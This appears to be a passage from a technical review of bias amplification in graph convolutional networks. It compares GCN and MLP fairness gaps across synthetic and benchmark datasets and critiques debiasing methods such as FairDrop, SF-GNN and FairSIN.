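*Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024) connects links to prediction gaps in two steps. The types of edge in a graph affect the accuracy of its subgroups, which in turn affects ΔSP and ΔEO. Two groups and two labels make four subgroups, such as S0Y1, the nodes in group 0 with label 1. An edge can join nodes in the same subgroup or in two different ones, which makes ten types. The table gives the expected effect of each type on the accuracy of the subgroups it joins, and the probability of such an edge in Syn-1, one of the paper's artificial graphs.

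| Type | Joins | Effect on accuracy | Probability in Syn-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | S0Y0–S0Y0 | raises | 0.008 |
| E2 | S0Y1–S0Y1 | raises | 0.004 |
| E3 | S1Y0–S1Y0 | raises | 0.004 |
| E4 | S1Y1–S1Y1 | raises | 0.006 |
| E5 | S0Y0–S1Y0 | raises | 0.002 |
| E6 | S0Y1–S1Y1 | raises | 0.002 |
| E7 | S0Y0–S0Y1 | lowers | 0.002 |
| E8 | S1Y0–S1Y1 | lowers | 0.002 |
| E9 | S0Y1–S1Y0 | lowers | 0.001 |
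| E10 | S0Y0–S1Y1 | lowers | 0.002 |

(The paper's heading for E8 names the same pair as E9, but the signs below it fit S1Y0–S1Y1.)

The table follows the rule that an edge helps the model classify both of its nodes if they share a label and hurts if they don't. This rule assumes that most edges join nodes with the same label. The signs in the table would change where neighbours reliably belong to the other class.

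The scheme also predicts the direction of a gap. Extra E1 and E4 edges help the model recognise label 0 in group 0 and label 1 in group 1. Group 0 then gets fewer false positives and group 1 gets fewer false negatives, so group 1's rate of positive predictions rises relative to group 0's. Extra E2 and E3 edges have the opposite effect. Extra E1 and E2 edges make the model more accurate on group 0 for both labels, which widens the accuracy gap between the groups but may leave ΔSP almost unchanged.

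### Two graphs with controlled bias

Qian and colleagues used the scheme to build two graphs of 5,000 nodes. Each node has 48 features, half of which depend on its label and half on its group. The MLP and the GCN both receive all 48, so information about a node's group can reach either model without coming from the node's neighbours. The results are averages over five runs, in percent and percentage points.

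| Graph | Label gap | Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | MLP | 78.8 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | GCN | 87.0 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | MLP | 71.0 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | GCN | 79.0 | 22.0 | 24.1 |

On both graphs the GCN is about eight points more accurate than the MLP, but its ΔSP is larger than both the MLP's and the label gap, so it amplifies bias relative to either baseline. The gaps might have been larger if Qian and colleagues had selected models for accuracy alone. For each model, they kept the training pass with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO among those within 5 to 10 percent of the best validation scores.

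The accuracies of the subgroups show where the gaps come from. The values marked "about" follow from the ΔEO and the other accuracies.

| Subgroup | Expected neighbours in Syn-1 (same label / other label) | Syn-1, MLP → GCN | Syn-2, MLP → GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0Y0 | 12.5 / 5 | 81.9 → 95.4 | 71.0 → 77.8 |
| S0Y1 | 7.5 / 3.8 | about 81 → 82 | about 73 → 89 |
| S1Y0 | 7.5 / 3.8 | 76.5 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 81.8 |
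| S1Y1 | 10 / 5 | 76.3 → 92.3 | 65.6 → 64.4 |

Syn-1 has four subgroups of nearly equal size, so using group membership would help the MLP little. The edge probabilities give S0Y0 and S1Y1 the most links within their own subgroup. These two subgroups gain 14 and 16 points from the graph, while the other two gain one to two. In all four, between 67 and 71 percent of neighbours share the node's label, so S0Y0 and S1Y1 have an advantage mainly because they have more neighbours. The GCN finds 92 percent of the positives in group 1 and about 82 percent in group 0. It also wrongly predicts label 1 for 21 percent of group 1's negatives and 5 percent of group 0's. Both differences raise group 1's rate of positive predictions relative to group 0's.

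The number of neighbours does not seem to explain the whole pattern. Applying the two-class model's averaging arithmetic to each subgroup's MLP accuracy gives about 86 percent for S1Y1 and 88 percent for S0Y1, but the GCN reached 92 and 82. A classifier could produce this kind of difference by also giving nodes in group 1 a higher score, which the group features would allow. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the edges.

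In Syn-2, S0Y1 and S1Y0 each contain 28 percent of the nodes, and the other two subgroups each contain 22 percent. The MLP already has a ΔSP close to the label gap. Qian and colleagues gave S0Y1 and S1Y0 denser links, so the graph favours the label that is already more common in each group. They also made the features noisier so that the models depend more on the graph. About 72 percent of the edges stay within a group, but only 62 percent join nodes with the same label, so averaging over neighbours strengthens the group signal more than the label signal. Compared with the MLP, the GCN improves on average and gains about 15 points on S0Y1, but it loses one point on S1Y1, the members of group 1 with that group's less common label.

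### Nodes whose neighbourhoods are unusual

The edge types describe a graph on average, but neighbourhoods within a subgroup can differ greatly. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (Loveland and Koutra, 2024) studies this variation through local homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that have its label. A GCN learns its weights from the neighbourhoods of the training nodes. If most of these are homophilous, the model learns to rely on neighbours, which leads to errors on nodes whose neighbours mostly have other labels. Loveland and Koutra call a test set out-of-distribution when its mix of local homophily levels differs enough from the training set's. They argue that the resulting errors can fall unequally on social groups when group and label are correlated.

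They support the argument with a linear network that adds each node's features to those of its d neighbours. Each node has a label feature with a typical size μ_l and a group feature with a typical size μ_s. The training data are as biased as possible, because every training node in group 0 has label 0 and every one in group 1 has label 1. Loveland and Koutra then compare two test nodes that have label 0 but belong to different groups. In a graph with homophily h, where both test nodes have local homophily h + α, the difference between their scores for the correct label is proportional to

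μ_s² / (μ_l² + μ_s²) × (1 + d(2(h + α) − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1))

For ten neighbours and h = 0.8, the second fraction takes these values:

| Local homophily of the test nodes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference relative to a typical node | 1.57 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | −1 | −1.29 |

The formula only partly supports Loveland and Koutra's conclusion that the difference grows as test nodes move away from the typical level. The difference is already present at α = 0, because the training data tie the group to the label. It shrinks to zero as local homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.45. Below 0.45 it grows again with the opposite sign, so the other group scores higher. A shift in homophily can reduce, remove or reverse a gap, and the gaps for different kinds of node can cancel out in an overall ΔSP.

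Loveland and Koutra ran experiments on three social networks. The task in Tolokers-Fair is to predict whether a crowd worker was banned, with language as the sensitive attribute. The tasks in Pokec-Fair and FB-Penn94-Fair are to predict a user's job and a student's major, both with gender as the sensitive attribute. For each network, they compared an ordinary random split with a shifted one, in which test nodes come mostly from homophily levels that are rare in training. They tested seven models and subtracted the MLP's ΔSP from each model's. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

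| Network | Label homophily | GCN's ΔSP minus MLP's, ordinary split | Shifted split | Change for GCN | Average change, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | 0.58 | −2 | 7 | +9 | +8.6 |
| Pokec-Fair | 0.38 | −34 | −22 | +12 | +13.6 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 0.39 | 6 | 1 | −5 | −3.4 |

The change was largest on Pokec-Fair, where the training and test sets differed most, and negative on FB-Penn94-Fair, where they differed least. Three networks are too few to establish the near-linear relationship that Loveland and Koutra see in this pattern. The changes are also hard to interpret because they track the difference between the GCN's gap and the MLP's. On Pokec-Fair, the GCN's gap is still 22 points smaller than the MLP's after the shift, so the GCN has lost part of its advantage. The difference could also grow because the MLP's gap fell.

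The paper highlights increases in ΔSP of up to 24 points on real networks and 30 on semi-synthetic ones, which are real networks with rewired edges. Both figures come from versions of GraphSAGE with an added fairness method. The GCN's largest increase was 12 points in each setting.

Loveland and Koutra rewired graphs to change homophily while keeping the size of the shift roughly constant. When most nodes were homophilous and the test nodes were not, the average ΔSP over all models rose by 8.8 points. In the reverse case, it fell by 5.4 points. They conclude that heterophilous nodes in homophilous graphs are at the greatest risk. The GCN results fit this conclusion less well than the average. The GCN's ΔSP rose by 6 to 8 points on the three homophilous graphs, but also by 9 and 12 points on two of the three heterophilous ones.

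### Models designed for heterophily

If relying too much on neighbours causes part of the gap, models that can give neighbours less weight should have smaller gaps. Loveland and colleagues tested this in 2022 by comparing GCNs, attention networks and the Simple Graph Convolution with four models, including GraphSAGE and H2GCN, that keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours' or carry them forward. They used artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges, and varied label homophily and sensitive homophily independently from 0.1 to 0.9.

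In one set of graphs, group and label were independent and equally common, so a gap between groups could come only from the features and the averaging. The models designed for heterophily had smaller gaps and higher F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on the positive class, in nearly every kind of neighbourhood. The GCN and its relatives did worst where label homophily and sensitive homophily differed strongly, with ΔSP worse by up to 18 percent and ΔEO by up to 35 percent. When the researchers made people in one group three times as likely to have a particular label, the advantage of the models designed for heterophily grew.

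They also weakened the group signal in the features to a quarter of its original strength, but the gaps of the GCN and its relatives fell by only a few percentage points. This fits the leakage calculation, in which averaging over mostly same-group neighbours recovers a faint signal.

Results on real networks were mixed. The table averages over the models in each set.

| Network | Models | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
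|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | GCN and relatives | 66 | 6 | 4 |
| Pokec-n | designed for heterophily | 69 | 1 | 2 |
| NBA | GCN and relatives | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| NBA | designed for heterophily | 72 | 4 | 11 |

On Pokec-n, the models designed for heterophily were better on all three measures. On the NBA network they had a smaller ΔSP but a larger ΔEO, and the network is too small to show which set of models is fairer. These results are averages over each set, so they don't show how a plain GCN compares with GraphSAGE.

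### Structure beyond homophily

Graph properties other than homophily can also produce a gap. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) generated 1,024 graphs for each of three kinds of social network, varying group sizes and the tendency to link within groups. They also measured other properties, such as how differently links are spread within each group and how diverse people's neighbours are. With GCNs, sensitive homophily alone had 89 to 97 percent of the explanatory power of all the measures combined. But after they controlled for it, graphs with more unequal structure still tended to have larger statistical parity gaps.

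Marey and colleagues studied link prediction, where a model recommends new connections and the gap is between pairs in the same group and pairs from different groups. They suggest their view applies equally to node classification, but did not test this.

Syn-1 illustrates the same point for nodes. If E1 to E4 all had the probability 0.0055, the average of their actual values, label homophily and sensitive homophily would barely change, but the four subgroups would have nearly equal numbers of same-label neighbours. Most of the GCN's gap should then disappear, according to Qian and colleagues' scheme. Swapping the probabilities of E1 with E2, E3 with E4 and E9 with E10 would also leave both coefficients almost unchanged, but would reverse the gap, because S0Y1 and S1Y0 would then have the densest links.

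## What measurements on real networks show

Researchers have measured the prediction gaps of GCNs many times, mostly on the same six graphs. In three of these graphs, the edges do not record any relationship between people. The GCN usually has a larger statistical parity gap than an MLP trained on the same data, but the difference varies several-fold between studies. Whether the GCN's gap also exceeds the label gap depends on the dataset.

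### The six standard datasets

The counts below are those of Qian and colleagues, who count each link between two people once.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Sensitive attribute | Label | What an edge means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | 617,958 | region | working field | link on a social network |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | 517,047 | region | working field | link on a social network |
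| NBA | 403 players | 10,621 | nationality | salary above the median | link on Twitter |
| German | 1,000 bank clients | 21,742 | gender | good or bad credit risk | similar credit accounts |
| Bail | 18,876 defendants | 311,870 | race | bail or no bail | similar criminal records and demographics |
| Credit | 30,000 card holders | 1,421,858 | age | default or no default | similar purchases and payments |

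The Pokec data date from 2012 and the NBA statistics from the 2016–17 season. An NBA player has about 53 neighbours among the 402 other players, so a two-layer GCN draws on much of the league for each prediction. Researchers merged Pokec's many working fields into two classes, which Qian and colleagues argue oversimplifies the data.

The German, Bail and Credit datasets began as tables with one row per person and no links. Researchers then linked people with similar rows. Two linked clients in German have similar accounts but may never have met.

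Datasets with the same name can also differ. Dai and Wang count 882,765 edges in Pokec-z, probably because they count a mutual link once in each direction. The difference is larger for Credit, which has 200,526 edges in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), about a seventh of the number in the table. Two results reported on Credit may therefore come from very different graphs.

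### A gap without any convolution

Dai and Wang compared the MLP and the GCN with a third model, an MLP that also receives a DeepWalk embedding of each node. DeepWalk computes this vector from random walks, and the vector records a person's position in the network. The third model never averages features over neighbours, however. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Network | Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
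|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | MLP | 65.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Pokec-z | MLP with embedding | 68.6 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-n | MLP | 63.1 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Pokec-n | MLP with embedding | 66.3 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| NBA | MLP | 63.6 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| NBA | MLP with embedding | 66.1 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| NBA | GCN | 71.2 | 7.9 | 17.8 |

On Pokec-z, the embedding raises ΔSP about halfway from the MLP's value to the GCN's. On Pokec-n it raises ΔSP 86 percent of the way, and on the NBA network the embedding model has a larger ΔSP than the GCN. The links can therefore carry the sensitive attribute into predictions without any convolution. Links in the Pokec samples rarely cross regions, so a person's position in the network is nearly enough to identify their region.

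Dai and Wang also trained a graph attention network, which chooses neighbours' weights from their features. It did not help much either, as its ΔSP was within one point of the GCN's on both Pokec samples.

The NBA results are much less reliable than the Pokec results, because the test set includes only about 50 overseas players. If a model gave half of the players a positive prediction without regard to nationality, the two groups' rates would still differ by chance, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. ΔSP is the absolute value of this difference, so it would average about 6 points for such a model, and the MLP's measured value is 6.0. Two models tested on the same players share some of this noise, but the three-point difference between the embedding model and the GCN still corresponds to fewer than two overseas players.

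### Three studies of the same networks

Jiang and colleagues and Qian and colleagues also trained an MLP and a GCN on these three networks.

| Network | Study | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP ΔSP | GCN ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Dai and Wang | 65.3 | 70.2 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Pokec-z | Jiang and colleagues | 70.5 | 71.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Pokec-z | Qian and colleagues | 65.2 | 69.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
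| Pokec-n | Dai and Wang | 63.1 | 70.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Pokec-n | Jiang and colleagues | 72.5 | 73.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | Qian and colleagues | 67.4 | 70.2 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| NBA | Dai and Wang | 63.6 | 71.2 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| NBA | Jiang and colleagues | 65.6 | 61.9 | 22.4 | 23.7 |
| NBA | Qian and colleagues | 67.3 | 72.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

All three studies found a larger ΔSP for the GCN than for the MLP on both Pokec samples, by 1.3 to 6.3 points. The GCN therefore amplifies the regional gap relative to the MLP, but there is weaker evidence that it amplifies the gap already in the labels. If the label gap is about 3 points, as in the downsampled data, the GCN's gap was clearly larger in the experiments of Dai and Wang and of Qian and colleagues, but about the same size in those of Jiang and colleagues.

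The number of labels probably explains much of the spread. Dai and Wang trained on 500 labelled users, and Jiang and colleagues trained on half of the data. More labels reduce the risk that a model learns a chance difference in label rates between the regions. They also improve the MLP, so the GCN gains less from the neighbours. On Pokec-z, the GCN was 4.9 points more accurate than the MLP in Dai and Wang's study, but only 1.3 points more accurate in Jiang and colleagues'.

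The studies also tuned their models differently. Jiang and colleagues gave every model two layers of 64 units, the same learning rate and 300 passes over the data. Qian and colleagues used 16 units and searched over the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings.

The rule for choosing which training pass to keep can matter as much as the model. Qian and colleagues, whose own rule favours small gaps, tested this with the debiasing method NIFTY on the German dataset. Selecting for small gaps gave a ΔSP of 2.6 points, compared with 8.2 for the lowest validation loss and 5.6 for the highest validation ROC AUC. With another method on the NBA network, selecting by ROC AUC kept a model that gave every player the same label, so its gap was zero and its accuracy was 48 percent.

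Sampling noise alone could explain why results on the NBA network differ between studies. Jiang and colleagues tested on a quarter of the players, including about 27 from overseas. One changed prediction therefore moves the overseas group's rate by almost four points. Their gaps of 22 to 24 points are larger than chance would usually produce, but may still reflect which players were in the test set. The studies also differ on whether the graph improves accuracy. The GCN was 3.7 points less accurate than the MLP in Jiang and colleagues' study, but five to eight points more accurate in the other two.

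Measurements by Dong and colleagues widen the range further. They found a ΔSP for the GCN of 10.4 points on Pokec-z and 14.7 on Pokec-n, where Jiang and colleagues measured about a quarter as much. Their GCN was also a weaker classifier, with a ROC AUC of 64.2 on Pokec-z against 74.9 in the study by Qian and colleagues. A large gap is therefore not simply a result of higher accuracy.

All of these Pokec results use region as the sensitive attribute. When Loveland and Koutra used gender instead, the GCN's gap was much smaller than the MLP's, as the theory of leakage predicts for mixed neighbourhoods.

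### Graphs built from similar features

In the German, Bail and Credit datasets, the edges are built from features the MLP already has. Qian and colleagues argue that such edges add no new information and may add noise. The label gap and the two homophily values in the table are calculated from the group counts and edge proportions they publish.

| Dataset | Label homophily | Sensitive homophily | Label gap | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP ΔSP | GCN ΔSP |
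|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.59 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Bail | 0.78 | 0.52 | 7.5 | 88.1 | 84.5 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Credit | 0.74 | 0.96 | 5.6 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 2.3 | 11.5 |

The MLP matches the GCN's accuracy on German and beats it by more than three points on Bail and Credit, and its ΔSP is much smaller on all three datasets. These results support the criticism that the datasets are poor tests of what a graph contributes, and they give little reason to build graphs from the original tables.

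German is an extreme example of the effect of sensitive homophily. Its edges join clients with the same label 59 percent of the time. Random links would do so 58 percent of the time, because 70 percent of the clients are good credit risks, so the edges carry almost no information about the label. However, they join clients of the same gender 80 percent of the time, against 57 percent by chance. Averaging over these neighbours strengthens the gender signal and leaves the label signal weak. The GCN is as accurate as the MLP, but its ΔSP is five times as large. The GCN's ΔSP varied widely over five runs, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points, but the difference from the MLP is larger.

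In Bail, by contrast, only 52 percent of the links join people of the same race, which is close to chance, even though the similarity measure includes demographic characteristics. Label homophily is well above its chance level of 53 percent, yet the GCN is less accurate than the MLP. The MLP is right 88 percent of the time, so a defendant's own features are already informative, and averaging them with those of about 33 others blurs them. The GCN's ΔSP equals the label gap and is almost ten times the MLP's, so the GCN amplifies the disparity relative to the MLP but not relative to the labels.

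DeepWalk's results on Bail support the view that the edges repeat information in the features. Dong and colleagues found that DeepWalk, which uses only the links, reached a ROC AUC of 87.2 there, compared with 84.6 for the GCN. On Credit and German, it reached only 53.6 and 56.9, little better than guessing. Its ΔSP was also far smaller than the GCN's on these two datasets, but this is little evidence about fairness because DeepWalk barely predicted the label.

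The MLP's small gap on Credit is probably misleading for a similar reason. About 77.9 percent of the card holders have the positive label, so a model that gave everyone this label would have an accuracy of 77.9 percent and a ΔSP of zero. Over five runs, the MLP had a mean accuracy of 76.9 percent (standard deviation 1.9) and a mean ΔSP of 2.3 (standard deviation 4.5). Four runs that labelled everyone positive, plus one with an accuracy of 73.0 percent and a ΔSP of 11.3, would produce these numbers. The published F1 scores and ΔEO values fit the same pattern.

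If this reading is right, the only MLP run that distinguished between customers had an accuracy of 73.6 percent and a gap of 11.5 points, about the same as the GCN. Credit then provides no evidence that the GCN is less fair than an MLP. The criticism of the edges still holds, because the MLP ranked customers better, with a ROC AUC of 71.4 against the GCN's 67.6.

### New datasets and their label gaps

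Qian and colleagues built replacement datasets in which the graph helps prediction and also carries bias. They created two artificial graphs, Syn-1 and Syn-2, edited the edges of German, Bail and Credit, and collected two networks from Twitter.

In Sport, the nodes are basketball and baseball players, and an edge means one player follows the other. The task is to predict a player's sport, and race is the sensitive attribute. In Occupation, the nodes are users in computer science or psychology, the task is to predict their field, and gender is the sensitive attribute. In both networks, the node features summarise the text of users' tweets.

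| Dataset | Label homophily | Sensitive homophily | Label gap | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP ΔSP | GCN ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New German | 0.75 | 0.79 | 7.5 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 7.3 | 24.5 |
| New Bail | 0.78 | 0.65 | 7.5 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| New Credit | 0.94 | 0.95 | 5.6 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 2.3 | 16.9 |
| Sport | 0.95 | 0.83 | 85.5 | 66.9 | 95.2 | 30.4 | 81.1 |
| Occupation | 0.95 | 0.62 | 33.5 | 78.6 | 81.7 | 21.4 | 25.2 |

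On all five networks, the GCN is more accurate than the MLP but has a larger ΔSP. Qian and colleagues conclude that using the graph often makes predictions considerably less fair. The label gaps change this conclusion for the two Twitter networks.

In Sport, 92 percent of the white players and 7 percent of the black players play baseball, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 85.5 points. The GCN's ΔSP is slightly smaller, at 81.1. The MLP's is much smaller, at 30.4, but because the two groups are nearly equal in size, a classifier can reach that value only by misclassifying at least 27 percent of the players. The MLP misclassified 33 percent. The GCN has a lower ΔEO than the MLP, 3.5 points against 9.0.

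In Occupation, 49 percent of the men and 16 percent of the women work in computer science. The GCN's ΔSP is about four points larger than the MLP's but about eight points smaller than this gap in the labels, so the GCN does not exaggerate the difference between men and women. Among computer scientists, the GCN is somewhat less equal than the MLP, with a ΔEO of 16.0 points against 13.1.

On the edited versions of German, Bail and Credit, the GCN's ΔSP exceeds the label gap. It is about three times as large on New Credit and New German and a third larger on New Bail. Part of this result comes from how Qian and colleagues edited the edges. For New Credit, they deleted links between customers with different labels, but only within the larger age group. (Their text gives the number as 30,000, but their edge counts imply 300,000.) The edit raised the share of a customer's neighbours with the same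 label from about 74 to about 95 percent in the larger group, while the share in the smaller group stayed at about 68 percent. The larger group's neighbourhoods thus became much more informative than the smaller group's, and the GCN's ΔEO rose from 9.6 to 24.3 points.

The edits also rely on the true labels of all nodes, including those in the test set. For New German, Qian and colleagues removed 4,000 links between clients with different labels and added 2,500 between clients with the same label and gender. The GCN's accuracy rose by more than ten points, but the new edges contained information about the labels it had to predict. These graphs show how a GCN behaves when edges are informative by design, but not how often real networks are like this.

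The label gaps in both tables describe whole graphs, while ΔSP describes test sets. In the larger datasets, a random test set should have almost the same label gap as the whole graph. German has only 1,000 clients, and if a quarter of them were in the test set, the test set's label gap could easily differ from 7.5 by six points. That difference is too small to explain a ΔSP of 24.5 or 36.7. On Bail, ΔSP and the label gap are equal in size, but both are published without a sign, so the group with the higher rate may not be the same in both.

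In the two tables, the GCN's gap is at or below the label gap on Bail, Sport and Occupation, where label homophily is clearly higher than sensitive homophily. It exceeds the label gap most on German and New German, where sensitive homophily is higher than label homophily. This matches the expectation that a GCN relies on group membership when averaging sharpens the group signal more than the label signal. New Bail fits less well, because its links follow labels more closely than race and the GCN's gap still exceeds the label gap by 2.5 points. The tables cover eight graphs, three of them edited copies of others, which is too few to establish a rule.

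### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The average difference between GCNs and MLPs looks smaller in newer comparisons. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues trained graph models and ordinary models on several standard fairness datasets and averaged the results. The GCN had an accuracy of 66.4 percent and a ΔSP of 8.6 points, and the MLP had 67.4 percent and 8.5 points. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method that ignores the graph, had 70.0 percent and 9.2 points.

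The standard deviations of ΔSP, 12.6 points for the GCN and 9.9 for the MLP, are larger than these averages. The averages also include models that made no useful predictions, such as the GCN that scored a ΔSP of zero because it gave every NBA player the majority label. The comparison therefore cannot be used to rank the models by fairness, and it does not contradict the consistent difference on Pokec.

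*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) addresses some of these problems. It covers the six standard graphs and three new ones taken from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about entities. Each of its five runs uses a different data split and tunes the models again, so the reported variation includes the effect of the choice of test nodes. The baselines are a GCN, GraphSAGE, an attention network and H2GCN. They do not include an MLP, so the benchmark cannot isolate what the graph contributes.

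On a GitHub dataset, *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) reports a ΔSP of 12.5 points and a ΔEO of 8.5 for a GCN. Adding random links lowered ΔSP to 11.0 and ROC AUC from 85.4 to 84.3, as one would expect if the original links carried information about both group and label. But without the label gap or an MLP's ΔSP for comparison, we can't tell whether the GCN amplified the bias in the data or only reproduced it.

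Researchers also still build graphs by linking nodes with similar features. Chatterjee and Venkatesh (2026), in *Fairness dynamics in graph neural networks*, used records of more than 7,000 defendants collected around COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending in the United States. They linked each defendant to the ten others with the most similar features and compared black and white defendants. They trained a GCN, GraphSAGE and an attention network, and also evaluated each before training, with its random starting weights.

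Training raised predictive performance and widened the gaps in positive predictions between subgroups. The GCN's gap was about 4 points before training and between 10 and 11 afterwards. Chatterjee and Venkatesh rightly call the smaller gap superficial, since an untrained network gives nearly everyone the same score. The attention network, which they describe as the fairest of the three, had a trained gap of about 10 points, only about one point from the other two. Their experiment has no MLP for comparison, so it shows little about the graph's effect, and the earlier results on German, Bail and Credit suggest that a graph of this kind may add nothing.

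None of these evaluations measures a model that an organisation uses to make decisions about people. COMPAS is in use, but Chatterjee and Venkatesh trained new networks on its records rather than testing the tool itself. Dong and colleagues write that financial agencies rely on graph networks and that the outcomes include racial disparities in rejection rates, but they cite earlier work for this and took all their own measurements on public benchmark graphs.

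The Tolokers network, whose labels record real bans, comes closest to evidence from a working platform. With education as the sensitive attribute, Guo and colleagues found a ΔSP of 9.0 points for the GCN, 6.6 for GraphSAGE and 1.2 for the attention network. The attention network's small gap may only mean that it labelled nearly everyone as not banned. Their benchmark has no MLP for comparison. In Loveland and Koutra's experiments on the same platform, which used language as the sensitive attribute, the GCN's gap was slightly smaller than the MLP's.

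## Methods for reducing the disparity

Researchers have tried to reduce a GCN's prediction gaps between groups by changing the edges, the features, the averaging and the training loss, which are all the points where group information enters or spreads. Most methods narrow the gaps measured on the standard datasets. Many also lose much of the accuracy gained from using the graph, and some narrow the gaps by giving nearly everyone the same label.

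### Removing or weakening edges

A GCN can learn people's region because most of their neighbours share it, so the most direct remedy is to delete edges within regions. FairDrop (2021) deletes edges at random, with a new selection in each pass over the training data. It keeps an edge between two groups with probability ½ + δ and an edge within a group with probability ½ − δ, where δ is a setting between 0 and ½. It requires group labels for the people at both ends of every edge.

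The arithmetic used earlier for leakage also gives the loss of signal. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that users in Pokec-n have an average of 16.5 neighbours, of whom 0.7 live in the other region. The last two columns show the factor by which averaging multiplies the squared signal-to-noise ratio when label homophily is 0.75. A value below 1 means that averaging weakens the signal relative to the noise.

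| Dropping | Neighbours kept | From own region | Factor for region | Factor for label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.5 | 96% | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| δ = 0.25 | 4.5 | 88% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| δ = 0.45 | 1.5 | 53% | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Removing the region signal requires dropping about nine in ten links, after which the graph hardly helps to predict the label. With moderate dropping, averaging still strengthens the region signal more than the label signal.

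Kariotakis and Konar tested FairDrop on link prediction in citation networks. They measured the gap in average predicted probability between links within groups and links across groups. FairDrop's gap was 2.2 points on Cora, 1.5 on Citeseer and 6.0 on Pubmed, compared with 3.1, 1.4 and 8.1 for APPNP, a model without any fairness method.

Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, weaken edges more selectively. Their method, SF-GNN, marks an edge as bias-prone if it joins two members of the same group and also meets one of two conditions. Either one of its ends has a high degree, or its two ends have a neighbour in common. In each averaging step, SF-GNN deletes a marked edge with a probability of 0.1 to 0.3, and otherwise multiplies its weight by a number between 0.7 and 0.9. The training loss also contains a penalty on unequal predictions:

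loss = cross-entropy + λ | average p̂ in group 0 − average p̂ in group 1 |

Here p̂ is the predicted probability of label 1, and λ rises from zero during the first 100 passes. SF-GNN needs every linked person's group for training but not for prediction.

The filter is mild, because a marked edge keeps between 49 and 81 percent of its weight on average. Even if every within-region link in Pokec-n kept 49 percent, the share of weight from a user's own region would fall only from 96 to 91 percent. The penalty should therefore account for most of the reduction in disparity, and the experiments mostly support this. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points. Income is a graph of census records linked by similarity, with race as the sensitive attribute.

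| Dataset | Accuracy, GCN → SF-GNN | ΔEO, GCN → SF-GNN | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, SF-GNN | ΔSP without filter | ΔSP without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 62.5 → 72.2 | 13.9 → 9.1 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| German | 65.1 → 70.6 | 4.2 → 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Credit | 66.0 → 72.5 | 6.4 → 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Income | 63.8 → 74.6 | 13.0 → 3.1 | 14.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 21.8 |
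| Pokec-n | 84.9 → 91.3 | 2.8 → 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Lu and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the filter contributes substantially. Removing it lowered ΔSP on German, Credit and Income, and filtering the same number of randomly chosen edges gave a lower ΔSP than the full method on every dataset except NBA, which is too small to be reliable. The filter does not explain the higher accuracy either. Without it, their network was still 5 to 10 points more accurate than the GCN, probably because of its residual connections, its normalisation or better tuning. The comparison does not include an MLP.

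### Neutralising the features

FairSIN, by Yang and colleagues, leaves the links in place and changes the features before any averaging. It adds to each person's features an estimate of what that person's neighbours in the other group look like. Many people have no such neighbours, so FairSIN first trains a small neural network φ to predict, from a person's own features x, the average features of their neighbours in the other group. It then replaces the features by

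x + δ φ(x)

where δ sets the strength. Training φ requires the groups of linked people.

In Yang and colleagues' analysis of leakage, a person's features favour their own group by a margin g. The other group's features have a margin of −g, so a perfect φ would leave a margin of (1 − δ)g. At δ = 1, the neutralised features would favour neither group on average.

Partial neutralisation reduces leakage less than it seems to, because the GCN then averages each person's features with their neighbours'. With 20 neighbours, 95 percent of them in the person's own group, averaging raises the signal-to-noise ratio about fourfold. If the noise stays the same, δ must be at least 0.76 to bring leakage back down to its level in the raw features. In Pokec-z, only the 37 percent of users with neighbours in the other region can be used to train φ, and they may not resemble the rest.

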